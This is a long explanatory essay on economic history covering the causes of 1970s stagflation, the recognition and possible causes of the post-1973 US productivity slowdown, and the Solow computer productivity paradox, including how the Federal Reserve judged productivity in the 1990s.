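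Few people liked the report. Gayon (2017) notes in *Debating International Keynesianism* that scholars have since treated it as the start of a turn to harsh anti-inflation policy, although the economist Robert Lucas attacked it at the time as too Keynesian. Cornwall (1978) made a stronger criticism in *Towards Full Employment and Price Stability*, a review with the same title as the report. The experts had traced the inflation largely to non-economic causes, yet they prescribed demand management and were optimistic that it would work. Two years after the report, the Iranian revolution set off another huge rise in oil prices. American inflation reached 11.3 percent in 1979 and 13.5 percent in 1980.

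The failed forecast does not refute the diagnosis, because bad luck can recur. In 2008 Blinder and Jeremy Rudd re-examined the evidence with revised data and newer statistical methods. They concluded that food and energy prices and the lifting of controls still accounted well for the two surges of inflation, and that critics were wrong to blame monetary policy.

### Did easy money come first?

Barsky and Kilian, who are among those critics, point out that the prices of other commodities began rising before the price of oil. The price of scrap metal nearly doubled between October 1972 and October 1973, and lumber and wood pulp almost doubled between 1971 and 1974, with no sign of a supply problem in any of these markets. Barsky and Kilian attribute oil's delay to long-term contracts that kept its price from responding quickly to demand. If so, the oil price rise was partly a result of the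 boom. Politics affected OPEC's decisions, but they think the increases would have been far less likely without excess demand for oil.

The recession also started earlier than the oil explanation suggests. The Federal Reserve tightened policy in early 1973, and consumer expectations and the index of leading indicators peaked that January. Two-thirds of the fall in consumer confidence over 1973 and 1974 came before the oil shock.

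Their next piece of evidence compares two price indexes. The consumer price index covers whatever households buy, including products made from imported oil, while the GDP deflator covers only what the country produces. More expensive imported oil must raise the consumer price index, but it need not raise the deflator, because people who spend more on fuel have less to spend on everything else. Of the five major oil price shocks between 1970 and 2000, only the two in the 1970s preceded large changes in deflator inflation. When oil prices collapsed in 1986, consumer prices fell sharply and the deflator barely responded.

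Barsky and Kilian then ask whether money alone could produce stagflation. In their model, some "sleepy" firms have not noticed that policy has changed and keep raising prices at last quarter's rate, while the others set prices according to current demand. The share of sleepy firms shrinks by about 8 percent a quarter, so a little over half of firms are still sleepy after two years. When money growth rises by 4 percentage points a year, output booms at first because prices lag behind. As more firms notice the change, inflation reduces the purchasing power of the new money, and output falls while inflation is still rising. Barsky and Kilian date the monetary expansion to early 1971 and compare the model's results with what happened.

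| Percent a year | Inflation, early 1971 to autumn 1973 | Inflation, late 1973 to early 1975 | Output growth, early 1971 to autumn 1973 | Output growth, late 1973 to early 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual US figures | 4.9 | 9.6 | 5.2 | −1.8 |
| Model in which the central bank reacts to inflation | 5.1 | 10.4 | 4.8 | −3.0 |
| Model in which it does not react | 5.1 | 12.0 | 4.9 | −2.0 |

The match is close for a model that leaves out oil, but Barsky and Kilian chose how quickly firms notice the change in monetary policy to best match the turning points of 1971 to 1975. The result therefore shows that money could have caused the stagflation, but not that it did. The tightening under Paul Volcker in 1980 is a fairer test, because they applied the version without a reaction to it unchanged. The model correctly produced a sharp recession in late 1982, but its inflation rate reached its low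 point in 1984, two years too early.

The evidence on the deflator is also less clear for the crucial years. Deflator inflation jumped when the government lifted price controls in April 1974, as Barsky and Kilian acknowledge, and Blinder's account predicts the same jump. Barsky and Kilian's commodity index leaves out food, although harvests really had failed. Later oil shocks did so little harm that Barsky and Kilian doubt oil was ever the main cause, while Blinder and Rudd think the economy has changed. *Oil Price Shocks, Monetary Policy and Stagflation*, published by the Reserve Bank of Australia, offers another possible reason, which is that higher oil prices do not lead to sustained inflation when the public trusts a central bank to keep prices stable.

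### Expectations that had already moved

That trust had weakened before 1973. Orphanides and Williams argue that repeated policy errors and rising inflation in the late 1960s unsettled expectations that years of stable prices had kept low, so people were already prepared to expect more inflation when the food and oil shocks hit. They estimated how prices behaved between 1969 and 2002 using professional forecasters' predictions and the first published data. A one-point rise in expected inflation added about 0.5 points to actual inflation, while a point of unemployment above the natural rate subtracted only about 0.3. They assumed that the weights on expected and past inflation sum to one, which gives past inflation the remaining weight of about 0.5. This assumption builds in Friedman and Phelps's claim that there is no lasting trade-off between inflation and unemployment, so the equation cannot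 test it.

Bond yields give some independent support. British government bonds that never mature yielded 6.4 percent in 1965 and 15.2 percent in 1975, according to Nelson. Their yields depend on what investors expect over the very long run, so a temporary burst of inflation would have moved them much less.

Burns worried about shifting expectations in December 1970, and in July 1971 he told Congress that the economy no longer followed its old rules.

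### Why the Federal Reserve did not act

If money was too loose, there must also be a reason policymakers left it that way for most of a decade. Nelson's explanation is that they did not think monetary policy could control inflation. In his account, they believed that interest rates and money had little effect on spending, that inflation came from costs, and that controls could therefore contain it instead.

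Belief in cost-push inflation and in wage and price controls was strongest from 1971 to 1973. After the controls collapsed, officials more readily admitted that excess demand contributed to inflation, but said they could do little about it. In 1975 Burns told Congress that the Federal Reserve had a negligible influence on long-term interest rates, which he thought were the ones that mattered. He also blamed budget deficits, as did Ronald Reagan, but in the 1980s the United States ran much larger deficits with lower inflation. Nelson adds that pressure to finance a deficit might explain why a central bank would stop interest rates from rising, but not why inflation-adjusted rates fell so far below their 1960s level.

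Evidence from Britain strengthens his case, because its officials held similar views but its inflation rose sharply at a different time. British prices rose by 9.5 percent in 1971, well before the oil shock, and by 24.7 percent in 1975. Governments in both countries took unpopular steps against inflation, which they would not have done if they had been indifferent to it. Edward Heath's government put Britain on a three-day working week when unions resisted its wage controls.

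Senators, journalists and Burns's predecessor at the Federal Reserve said much the same about the unions as Burns did, and few of them had a record of monetary policy to defend. This makes it more likely that Burns believed what he said, although public statements are imperfect evidence of belief and a central banker has an obvious motive to blame the unions. Nelson treats the misjudged output gap as a secondary cause but thinks it explains a sizable part of the inflation.

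### What is settled, and who was nearly right

Few economists now defend a permanent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Most also accept that monetary policy was too loose, that inflation expectations had drifted up before the oil shock, and that food and energy prices caused much of the double-digit spikes in consumer price inflation. Even Barsky and Kilian agree with Blinder on the last point.

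Economists still disagree about how much each cause contributed and why policymakers acted as they did. Lubik and Matthes (2016), in *Indeterminacy and Learning*, divide the explanations into bad luck, bad policy and bad data, and try to combine the last two. Their simulated central bank re-estimates a crude model of the economy every quarter from error-ridden initial data, then chooses the policy that looks best. It unintentionally responds too weakly to inflation, tightens in late 1974, relents in 1975 when growth drops, and gradually toughens after that. When they gave the simulated bank accurate data, its weak response lasted well into the 1990s. In their account, better data alone would not have corrected policy while the bank used the wrong model.

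Friedman and Phelps came closest to today's view among economists writing at the time. Friedman was also right that cost pressures could not sustain inflation unless monetary policy accommodated them, though many economists think he understated the short-run effects of food and oil prices. Phillip Cagan also doubted the supply-shock explanation early on, for monetary reasons.

Few officials followed them, partly because the evidence seemed to point the other way. Policymakers had restrained demand in 1969 and 1970, and unemployment had risen while inflation hardly moved. In May 1974 the *Los Angeles Times* described tight money as an old cure that had failed when last tried. Money growth had also soared in 1971 and 1972 while inflation fell, because controls held prices down and because inflation follows money growth with a long delay. Nelson reports that money growth peaked roughly two to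 three years before inflation in the decade's two big episodes, so anyone checking Friedman's theory against the previous twelve months would have rejected it.

Money growth was not a reliable warning of inflation either. Barsky and Kilian's own figures show a third worldwide surge in money growth in 1985 and 1986, after which inflation stayed low. Their explanation is that people rebuilt their money holdings once they trusted central banks again, which is plausible but easier to say in hindsight. Friedman had said that nobody could know the natural rate of unemployment with any precision, so he could warn officials that their target was dangerous but could not give them a figure to replace it.

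In 2021, as prices rose after the pandemic, the Federal Reserve again mainly blamed supply and called the inflation largely "transitory". Its chair, Jerome Powell, dropped the word that November, and consumer price inflation peaked at 9.1 percent in June 2022. A year later it was close to 3 percent, with unemployment still under 4 percent, which fits a supply explanation better than the events of the 1970s did. In 2022, Adam Shapiro of the San Francisco Federal Reserve attributed about half of the rise in inflation to supply and a third to demand. Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard concluded in 2023 that energy, food and shortages had caused most of the early surge, and that the tight labour market mattered little at first but had more lasting effects. In 2024, Domenico Giannone and Giorgio Primiceri found that demand had been the main cause. Officials in 2021 were therefore probably right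 about much of the cause and wrong about how long the inflation would last, but economists have not yet agreed on how much supply and demand each contributed.

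## How long did it take to recognise the productivity slowdown, and was its cause found?

Economists took most of the 1970s to agree that the productivity slowdown was lasting, and they still disagree about its cause. Output per hour in American nonfarm businesses grew by close to 3 percent a year from 1948 to 1973 and by about 1.5 percent a year from 1973 to 1995. If the faster rate had continued, an hour of work in 1995 would have produced about 38 percent more than it did.

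### Nine years of downward revisions

The Council of Economic Advisers still put trend productivity growth at 2.8 percent a year in 1971 and gave no estimate in 1972 or 1973. It then cut its estimate to 2.4 percent in 1974, 2.1 percent in 1977 and 1.5 percent in 1979. Edge and colleagues conclude that economists took about five years to fully appreciate the size of the slowdown.

The cut of early 1974 probably reflected the weaker growth of the late 1960s. It can hardly have been a response to the slowdown that economists now date to 1973, because almost none of that slowdown was in the data yet. Nordhaus had already studied the earlier weakening in detail in *The Recent Productivity Slowdown* (1972). He corrected productivity growth for the business cycle and found that it had fallen from 3.20 percent a year in 1948–55 to 2.54 percent in 1955–65 and 2.03 percent in 1965–71.

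Nordhaus then divided the economy into twelve industries and calculated how much productivity growth would have slowed if each industry had kept its own steady growth rate and only the mix of industries had changed. He found a slowdown of 0.90 points, out of the actual 1.17. Much of this came from farming. In 1948 farm work took up 18 percent of all hours and produced about a third as much per hour as the average job. Moving 1 percent of the workforce from such farms into average jobs raises output per hour by about 0.65 percent, even if neither kind of job becomes more productive. By 1971 farming took up only 5 percent of hours, so there were few people left to move. Meanwhile employment was shifting towards services and government, where measured productivity was low.

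Nearly as large a part came from finance, insurance and real estate, but this part is less convincing. The sector's official output includes imputed rent on owner-occupied homes, which takes almost no labour to produce, so changes in the sector's weight can move measured productivity without much change in anybody's work.

Nordhaus expected the mix of industries to go on changing, so he forecast productivity growth of about 2.1 percent a year for the rest of the 1970s. George Perry, who had forecast 2.86 percent, blamed the slowdown on the growing share of women and young people in the workforce and expected growth to recover once that share settled. Robert Solow, discussing Nordhaus's paper, pointed out that the two explanations overlapped, since women often took jobs in services and government. But Perry's explanation implied that adult men who took those jobs would keep their higher productivity,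 while Nordhaus's implied that they would have the same low productivity as everyone else there.

Edward Denison, the leading authority on the sources of American growth, told Congress in 1972 that there had been no slowdown. Optimists thought the weak figures of 1969 and 1970 were an unusually strong reaction to the business cycle, and productivity was rebounding at the time. Beatrice Vaccara of the Bureau of Economic Analysis disagreed with both them and Nordhaus. Using 65 industries instead of Nordhaus's twelve, she found that most had slowed, and that the changing mix of industries accounted for only about 45 percent of the slowdown.

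Nordhaus's forecast was the better one, and the Council reached the same figure of 2.1 percent five years later. He had detected a real change early, but his explanation could account for only a small part of the slowdown that followed. It assumed steady productivity growth within each industry, whereas after 1973 growth slowed in ten of the twelve major industry groups.

### Why the data were easy to explain away

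Perry was still very optimistic about the productivity trend in 1977. Peter Clark, then on the Council's staff, published a detailed analysis of the slowdown and its causes in 1978. Academic economists began to agree only around 1979.

Economists had a respectable reason to wait. Firms are slow to hire and fire, so when output drops they keep more workers than they need for a while, and output per hour falls. Gordon and Sayed (2024), in *A New Interpretation of U.S. Productivity Growth Dynamics, 1950-2023*, find that in the decades before 1985, when output growth moved one percentage point away from its trend, productivity growth usually moved 0.3 to 0.7 points in the same direction. The recession of 1973–75 was the deepest since the Second World War, so anyone would have expected very poor productivity figures. Output per worker on Denison's measure fell by 5.6 percent in those two years.

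The optimists had not expected productivity to stay below its old path afterwards, because in earlier recoveries it had returned to it. Denison's measure fell by an average of 0.5 percent a year between 1973 and 1976, even with the upswing of 1976 included. It took several years of recovery to show that the shortfall was permanent, and by then the Council had cut its estimate twice.

Some doubt remained even in 1980, when Nordhaus tested in *Responses to the Productivity Slowdown* whether the break after 1973 could be chance. With data from 1949 onwards, productivity growth was 1.3 percentage points lower after 1973, with a standard error of 0.63, just enough to be statistically significant. With data from 1912 onwards, the drop was 0.98 points and the standard error 1.0, so it could easily have been chance. He calculated from the longer record that the country should expect six years that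 bad about once a decade.

By then the official figures made the slowdown look worse than it does today. They showed nonfarm productivity growing by 0.5 percent a year from 1973 to 1979, while Edge and colleagues, using data from 2004, put the trend of the 1970s at about 1.5 percent. The two are not strictly comparable, because a trend smooths over the recession. Still, the Council's estimate of 1.5 percent was closer to this later estimate than the official figures of the time were.

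### Dividing up the blame

Once economists accepted the slowdown, they tried to split it among possible causes by growth accounting. The method starts from a simple relationship:

growth in output per hour = capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour + effect of changes in the quality of labour and capital + everything else

"Everything else" is total factor productivity. For the capital term, Norsworthy, Harper and Kunze (1979) found in *The Slowdown in Productivity Growth* that capital per hour grew by about 2.2 percent a year from 1965 to 1973 and by 0.6 percent a year from 1973 to 1978. Capital receives roughly a third of income, so this drop of 1.6 points should have cut labour productivity growth by about half a point a year.

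Norsworthy and colleagues at the Bureau of Labor Statistics also set out a test that many popular explanations fail. A factor can explain a slowdown only if it reduced growth more during the slowdown than before it. Regulation that lowers growth by 0.1 percentage points in every period, for example, cannot explain why growth slowed.

Two surveys followed in 1980. Nordhaus's ends with his best guess after reading the other studies. Kendrick's, *Survey of the Factors Contributing to the Decline in U.S. Productivity Growth*, estimates the contribution of almost every factor. The table compares their estimates with those of Norsworthy and colleagues. A negative number means the factor worked against the slowdown.

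| Contribution to the slowdown, in percentage points a year | Norsworthy and colleagues | Kendrick | Nordhaus, 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years compared | 1948–65 and 1973–78 | 1948–66 and 1973–78 | 1948–65 and 1973–79 |
| Total slowdown | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Slower growth of capital | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Age, sex and schooling of workers | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Shifts between industries | Counted in the two rows above | 0.5 | 0.3 |
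| Research and new knowledge | No estimate | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Regulation | Pollution equipment only, counted under capital | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Energy prices | No separate estimate | No separate estimate | 0.2 |
| Slower growth of output and weak demand | No estimate | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Poorer land and mineral deposits | No estimate | 0.2 | No estimate |
| Unexplained | 1.1 | 0 | 1.0 |

Denison's 1979 book left even more unexplained, though its figures do not fit into these columns because he measured output per worker and used other periods. His residual, which he had long treated as the contribution of new knowledge, was 1.4 percentage points a year from 1948 to 1966 and turned negative after 1973. He called the slowdown a mystery.

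Kendrick's zero is less impressive than it looks because it rests partly on assumption. He thought a negative figure for knowledge was implausible when technology was still advancing, so he replaced Denison's residual for the years after 1966 with his own estimate. Research spending had fallen from 3.0 percent of national output in 1964 to 2.2 percent in the late 1970s, and the accumulated stock of research was growing half as fast as before. He assumed that the small improvements people make on the job had slowed in proportion, which was reasonable, but nobody had measured it. For the earlier period he kept Denison's residual, so his figures were bound to account for all the fast growth of those years.

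### When did the mystery begin?

Denison and Norsworthy's team agreed that productivity growth had slowed in two stages, after about 1965 and again after 1973, but disagreed about which stage was hard to explain. Norsworthy's team could explain almost none of the first one-point drop, but all except 13 percent of the second. They concluded that the unexplained decline was largely over and that the remaining problem was weak investment. Denison thought the drop before 1973 was easy to understand and the later one was not.

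The disagreement was mainly about how overheated the economy was in 1965. Denison judged that unusually intense demand had temporarily raised productivity that year, making measured growth from 1965 to 1973 too low by 0.70 percentage points a year. Applying this correction to his opponents' figures reduced the unexplained drop before 1973 from 0.95 points to 0.19 and increased the one after 1973 from 0.15 to 0.85. Norsworthy objected that the correction implied a gap of 6 percent between 1965 and 1973, which he found implausibly large. Robert Gordon added that, judging by the labour market, the economy was about equally tight in both years.

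Neither version got rid of the mystery. The unexplained part of the whole slowdown was 1.10 points without Denison's correction and 1.04 with it.

The capital explanation was also weaker than it appeared, because it depended on how capital was measured. Norsworthy and colleagues used the net capital stock, which falls as machines lose value with age. A gross measure counts a machine in full until its owner scraps it. Denison compared the two and found that growth in capital per worker had dropped by 1.74 percentage points after 1973 on the net measure but by only 0.85 on the gross one. Martin Baily, another discussant, looked at equipment alone in nonfinancial companies and found that its growth had hardly slowed. He suspected that new machine tools and computers did more for productivity than buildings and inventories, whose growth had slowed much more.

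Later figures support the doubters. Gordon and Sayed find that between 1950 and 1995 labour productivity grew about one percentage point a year faster than total factor productivity. That difference is the contribution of capital and better-qualified workers, and if it was about the same before and after 1973, they cannot explain the slowdown. By the late 1980s official figures also showed total factor productivity slowing by about as much as labour productivity. The advice to concentrate on investment therefore rested on an explanation that revised data have considerably weakened.

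### Suspects that did not fit the timing

Perry's explanation was the changing age and sex of the workforce, but a cause of the slowdown must reduce growth more during the slowdown than before it. Kendrick estimated that these changes took 0.1 percentage points a year off productivity growth from 1948 to 1966, 0.4 points from 1966 to 1973 and 0.2 points from 1973 to 1978. The effect shrank after 1973, when growth fell most. His estimates also assume that differences in pay reflect differences in productivity, which Baily doubted for men and women.

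Michael Darby's *The US Productivity Slowdown* was the one serious attempt to defend the idea that the break in 1973 was a statistical illusion. Darby adjusted the figures for demographic change and for distortions that he traced to the price controls of the early 1970s, and found equal productivity growth in 1965–73 and 1973–78. His conclusion was arguable when there were only five years of data after 1973, but it is much harder to maintain now, because slow growth lasted until the mid-1990s, long after the controls had ended and the baby boomers had gained experience.

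Regulation did fit the timing of the slowdown. Denison estimated that environmental, health and safety rules reduced growth by 0.13 percentage points a year in 1967–73 and 0.35 in 1973–76. His estimates covered direct costs, such as money spent on filters that add nothing to measured output. Nordhaus suspected that indirect effects, such as abandoned projects and delayed inventions, were significant too, but nobody had a good way to measure them. Evidence from particular industries was mixed. Robert Hall cited studies of coal mining which found that the weak productivity was in unionised mines and that federal safety standards had little effect. Norsworthy and colleagues found that pollution equipment had only a small effect in manufacturing, where the effect should have been largest.

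Growth accounting attributed little of the slowdown to energy, although energy seemed the obvious cause because the oil shock came just as growth fell. The method weights each input's effect on output by its share of costs, and energy's share was modest. If energy makes up 5 percent of costs and firms use 10 percent less of it per hour worked, output per hour falls once, by about 0.5 percent. Most estimates that Nordhaus reviewed put energy's contribution at 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points a year. Robert Rasche and John Tatom estimated 1.3 points, but only by assuming that firms could quickly adjust their buildings and machines to the new prices, which Nordhaus found implausible.

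Energy could also have mattered indirectly, because machines need power and higher energy prices make them less attractive relative to workers. Hourly pay rose more than four percentage points a year faster than the cost of using capital from 1965 to 1973, but only one point faster from 1973 to 1978. Norsworthy and colleagues thought this might explain why firms hired so many people and invested so little after 1973. Michael Wachter, who discussed their paper, called the idea largely speculative.

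### Nordhaus returns to the evidence

In *Retrospective on the 1970s Productivity Slowdown* (2004), Nordhaus returned to the question with much better industry data. The government's comprehensive data started only in 1977, too late to study a change in 1973, so he and Alexandra Miltner built a continuous set of output, price and productivity data for all industries from the late 1940s to 2001. The evidence for the slowdown had held up through three decades of revisions and criticism. According to *The Productivity Slowdown of the 1970s* (2005), NBER's summary of the study, the slowdown was the largest since the Second World War, though smaller than one that began in the early 1900s.

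Nordhaus calculated each industry's contribution to the slowdown and added them up. In one version he weighted productivity growth by each industry's share of total spending, so an industry with a 3 percent share whose growth slows by 5 points takes 0.15 points off the total. On this measure, productivity growth was 0.69 points a year lower in 1973–95 than in 1959–73. The traditional measure, which subtracts the growth of inputs from the growth of output, shows a larger drop. Both drops are far smaller than the 2.5 points he was trying to explain in 1980, partly because he now left out the rapid growth before 1959 and included the years after 1979, when growth was less weak.

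The worst slowdowns were in pipelines, car repair, and oil and gas extraction. Industries that the energy crises had hit hard, including electricity and other utilities, car manufacturing and air transport, accounted for about two-thirds of the total slowdown. Nordhaus wrote that "the energy shocks were the earthquake" and that the industries that slowed most were near its epicentre. In 1980, his best guess had been that energy explained 0.2 points of the 2.5-point slowdown.

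The two results are compatible because growth accounting estimates how much output the economy lost by using less energy per hour worked, while the industry figures show where growth slowed. An industry can slow for reasons that have little to do with the price of oil.

Several of these industries had other troubles. Electricity companies had exhausted the savings from building ever-larger power stations and had overestimated demand. Oil companies were running out of good places to drill. The amount of oil they found per foot drilled fell by about 1 percent a year before 1974 and by 12 percent a year from 1974 to 1978, when the drop was partly due to high prices making poor sites worth trying.

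Productivity growth in both industries had also begun to slow before the oil shock, so the shock cannot have started either slowdown, though it probably made both worse. In Commerce Department figures that Kendrick reproduces, productivity growth in utilities fell from 6.1 percent a year in 1950–66 to 4.0 percent in 1966–73 and 1.0 percent in 1973–77. In mining, which includes oil, it fell from 4.5 to 2.0 to −4.4 percent over the same periods.

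### What happened when oil became cheap again

Oil prices collapsed in 1986. If expensive energy had been holding productivity back, growth should have recovered within a few years, but it did not recover until the mid-1990s. Gordon and Sayed note that productivity grew 1.7 percent a year in the 1980s, slower than in any earlier decade since at least 1889, and that only the 2010s have been slower since.

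One reply is that the damage need not have reversed when oil prices fell. A firm that had scrapped an inefficient plant would not rebuild it in 1986, and engineers who had spent a decade learning to save fuel could not recover that time. Nordhaus described aftershocks that faded as the economy moved from oil to electronics. This explains why the lost output never returned. It explains less well why growth stayed slow for nine years after the price collapse, since a one-off loss lowers the level of productivity but does not keep slowing its growth. Energy is a plausible cause of the sharp drop after 1973, but it does not explain well why the slowdown lasted so long.

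Gordon and Sayed's estimates also make the date of the slowdown less certain. They estimated trend productivity growth by removing the part of its movements associated with unemployment. The resulting trend falls fairly steadily from the early 1950s to the early 1980s. A more common method, which smooths the productivity data alone, shows an acceleration in the 1960s that they consider an artefact of the long boom. At the 1979 discussion, Nordhaus had already wondered whether productivity growth had been drifting down for most of the postwar period without distinct breaks.

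If so, no event in 1973 can be the main cause. But their method assumes that the trend changes gradually, so it would spread even a sudden break over several years. The paper is mainly about the 2010s and offers no explanation for the earlier slowdown. Its results make a gradual decline more credible but do not rule out an extra drop in 1973.

A gradual decline would fit an older idea, that productivity growth was unusually fast in the postwar decades. In 1980 Nordhaus attributed about 65 percent of the slowdown to what he called depletion, meaning a shortage of good opportunities as well as of oil. Farms had few workers left to release to other industries, large plants had used up their economies of scale, and great inventions seemed to him to be arriving less often. He admitted that he had reached the 65 percent estimate mostly by elimination.

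Kendrick's long-run figures partly support the idea. Output per hour in the business economy grew by 2.0 percent a year from 1889 to 1919, 2.4 percent from 1919 to 1948 and 3.1 percent from 1948 to 1973. A return to the earlier pace would account for roughly half of the fall from 3 percent to 1.5, but not the rest, because growth after 1973 was slower even than before the war.

Economists now agree that the slowdown happened and roughly how large it was, and most place it in total factor productivity. They agree much less about its cause. A commentary from the think tank AEI on the slowdown's fiftieth anniversary still listed several possible causes, including the oil shock and the exhaustion of the great inventions of the industrial age. Most specialists would accept that energy, regulation and the end of the move off the farms each contributed, but they dispute how much of the slowdown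 these factors leave unexplained. Some of the unexplained part may be growth that statisticians failed to measure. Productivity growth picked up again in the mid-1990s before anyone had established why it had slowed.

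## Why were computers so hard to see in the productivity figures?

The best-known sentence about computers and productivity comes from *We'd Better Watch Out*, a book review in *The New York Times*: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (Solow, 1987). Solow was reviewing a new book on American manufacturing by Stephen Cohen and John Zysman. They believed programmable machines had revolutionised manufacturing, but wrote that they did not need to show a break in productivity growth. Solow called this a cop-out. He wrote that everyone felt they had lived through a technological revolution, yet productivity growth had slowed everywhere, including in Japan.

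Solow won the Nobel prize in economics that October, and economists soon treated his remark as a major puzzle, the Solow paradox. They wanted to know why growth had not sped up again after companies had spent billions of dollars on computers. This was a separate question from what had caused the slowdown after 1973.

### Output that statisticians missed

One possibility was that computers had raised output in ways that statisticians did not count. In *The Productivity Slowdown, Measurement Issues, and the Explosion of Computer Power*, Baily and Gordon (1988) found large productivity gains in the official figures for the industry that made computers. The businesses that bought the machines seemed to have gained very little, and Baily and Gordon asked what "black hole" the computers were disappearing into. Government statisticians had recently begun adjusting computer prices for quality, so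 that a machine with twice the power counted as roughly twice as much computer. On this basis, computer prices had fallen by 14 percent a year since 1969, and productivity in the industry that included computer makers had risen by nearly 12 percent a year since 1979. From 1979 to 1987, output per hour grew by 3.4 percent a year in manufacturing but by only 0.3 percent in the rest of the nonfarm economy.

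One proposed explanation was that the figures missed gains in convenience. A cash machine lets a customer withdraw money at midnight, but counting withdrawals does not capture that benefit. Some computing may also be profitable for a firm without adding to the economy's output, for example if a bank uses it to win customers from a rival.

But statisticians had always missed some improvements, so their errors could explain a slowdown only if those errors grew after 1973. Baily and Gordon concluded that measurement errors were unlikely to account for more than about 0.5 points of the 1.6-point slowdown.

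The economic historian Paul David came to a similar view. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) describes a deliberately extreme calculation. It assumes that statisticians overstate price rises by 1.6 points a year in industries whose output is hard to measure, such as finance, trade and construction, and make no errors elsewhere. These industries' share of private output rose from about 50 percent in 1947–69 to about 60 percent in 1969–90, so the error in annual growth of total output rises by 0.10 × 1.6, or 0.16 points. The original calculation, which used slightly different years, explained only 12 percent of the slowdown in labour productivity.

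David thought new products might matter more. Statisticians usually left a product out of their price indexes until it had won a sizeable market, so they missed the early years when its price fell fastest. He estimated that new products rose from about 9 to 46 percent of the stock of an average supermarket between the mid-1970s and 1992, assuming it stocked half of all new products. Jack Triplett of the Brookings Institution objected that the number of new products had grown faster before 1972 than after. David replied that what mattered was how quickly new products replaced old ones. Nobody had a good estimate of how much this added to the error in measured productivity growth.

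### Factories built around a steam engine

David's preferred explanation was that businesses had not yet reorganised themselves to use computers well. He had made the argument in 1990 by comparing computers with electric motors, which had been slow to raise productivity because owners had built their factories around steam. According to History News Network, a steam-powered factory had one huge engine that drove all the machines through belts running at the same speed, so owners stacked the machines on several floors around it.

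A factory owner who replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The bigger gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own small motor, because they could then build on one level and arrange the machines in the order the work required. This took decades because it required new buildings and working habits. David expected computers to follow a similar path. He thought enthusiasts suffered from "technological presbyopia", or long-sightedness, because they could see the distant benefits clearly but not the obstacles in the way.

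David's argument explained why gains might come late, but not when they would come or how large they would be. In 1997 the economists Alan Blinder and Richard Quandt complained that the long run was too vague a period to be much use in managing an economy. Other economists went further than David, arguing that the effort of learning to use information technology (IT) had itself caused the slowdown of the 1970s. Samuel Kortum questioned whether the learning costs were large enough, and Andreas Hornstein showed that the result depended on how a model assumed that firms learn.

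### A small share of a large economy

The simplest explanation was that businesses did not yet own enough computers to make much difference. Triplett (1998), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, listed it first among the common explanations he reviewed. Economists argue for it using growth accounting, multiplying computers' share of income by the growth of the computer stock.

If 1 percent of national income comes from computers and the stock of them grows by 20 percent a year, they add 0.01 × 20, or 0.2 percentage points, to annual growth. That is a small part of normal growth of around 3 percent, even though the stock of computers doubles in less than four years.

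The actual figures were close to those in this example. Daniel Sichel, then at the Federal Reserve Board, estimated that from 1987 to 1993 computer hardware earned about 0.9 percent of income and grew by 17 percent a year, while software earned 0.7 percent and grew by 15 percent. Together they added about 0.26 percentage points to annual growth.

Computers were hard to see because they earned a small share of national income, even though each machine had to earn a lot relative to its value. *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (Oliner and Sichel, 2000) calculates that a personal computer in 1997 had to earn about 68 percent of its value a year. That included 4 percent as an ordinary return, 30 percent to cover depreciation and 34 percent to cover the fall in computer prices. A computer worth $1,000 therefore had to earn $680 a year. If computers earned 1 percent of national income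 at that rate, all of them together were worth only about 1.5 percent of a year's output.

Stephen Oliner and Sichel had first made this argument six years earlier in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited* (1994), which answered critics who said that companies were not getting their money's worth from IT. They concluded that the apparent puzzle came from unrealistic expectations.

David accepted the arithmetic but not the conclusion. The small stock of computers explains why they added little to growth, but not why total factor productivity had almost stopped growing. The method also assumes that computers earn the same net return as any other investment. If computers were as revolutionary as people thought, they should also have brought benefits that their owners did not capture, and David wanted to know where those benefits were.

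Of the explanations offered before 1995, the easiest to test was that the stock of computers was too small to add much to growth. If so, computers' contribution to growth should rise sharply once businesses bought many more of them. Doubling both computers' share of income and the growth rate of the stock would quadruple that contribution, from 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points.

### What the Federal Reserve heard from businesses

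Anderson and Kliesen (2010), in *FOMC Learning and Productivity Growth (1985-2003)*, read verbatim transcripts of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee and found that optimism about computers had already proved wrong once. In 1983 the staff estimated trend productivity growth at about 1 percent, which the chairman, Paul Volcker, called pessimistic. The following year Frank Morris, president of the Boston Federal Reserve, reported that firms expected extraordinary gains from their new equipment, most of it electronic. The staff kept its estimate at 1¼ percent. Data available in 2010 show that productivity grew by 1.4 percent a year in the 1980s, so the staff had been nearly right.

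Alan Greenspan, who succeeded Volcker in 1987, asked in August 1992 whether the trend might be higher than 1 percent. David Stockton, a staff economist, reminded him of the disappointment of the 1980s and said he would not bet on it. *How Does the FOMC Learn About Economic Revolutions?* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2011) describes how, that December, Greenspan gave the committee two possible reasons why output was recovering with so little hiring. Firms might be using their workers and machines more fully after the recession, which would bring only a temporary gain, or the trend itself might have risen.

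Greenspan's evidence for a higher trend came mostly from businesspeople. At a breakfast, manufacturers had told him their restructuring was only beginning. An old friend whose company once supplied motors to steel mills now thought in terms of complete computer systems for running a factory. Greenspan suspected that computers had done little for productivity earlier because firms had lacked the software, and he cited Microsoft's share price as a sign of what good software was worth. He added that nobody would know for a while.

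The official figures did not support Greenspan. In the first half of 1993 measured business productivity fell, while manufacturing productivity was rising by 4½ to 5 percent a year. He decided that something was wrong with the numbers, and by December 1995 he was telling the committee that "the data are lousy". He argued that when companies trained their staff, they created value that nobody counted as investment, and he drew on David's history of the electric motor. He also called his view a hypothesis that might take five to ten years to confirm.

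In 1996 Greenspan asked two staff economists, Carol Corrado and Larry Slifman, to examine the official productivity data by sector. They found that measured productivity in unincorporated service businesses had fallen by about half a percent a year for two decades. Few people believed that lawyers, doctors and consultants had really become less productive over that time. The most likely explanation was that the price indexes overstated inflation in services and so understated output. Greenspan used the study to resist colleagues who wanted to raise interest rates.

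### How quickly the estimates changed

At first the staff lowered their estimate of trend growth. In February 1997 they cut it from 1.1 to 0.9 percent, although they thought productivity had just grown at a rate of 2½ percent. They regarded that year's strong growth as temporary. Outside forecasters were not much more optimistic. That October the newsletter Left Business Observer noted that productivity had grown more slowly in the current expansion than in any other since 1947.

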